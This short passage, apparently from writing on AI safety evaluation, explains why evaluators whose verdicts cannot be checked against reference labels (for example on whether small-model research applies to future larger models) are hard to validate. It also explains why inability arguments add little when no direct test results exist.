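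For some verdicts, nobody can supply a reference label in time. If an evaluator judges whether research on a small model applies to a much larger one that doesn't exist yet, human experts may disagree, and no program can check the answer. The developer can still test the evaluator on older questions of the same kind whose answers are now known, but has to assume that the new question is similar enough for those results to carry over. An inability argument helps little here, because it makes direct test results more believable and there are none.
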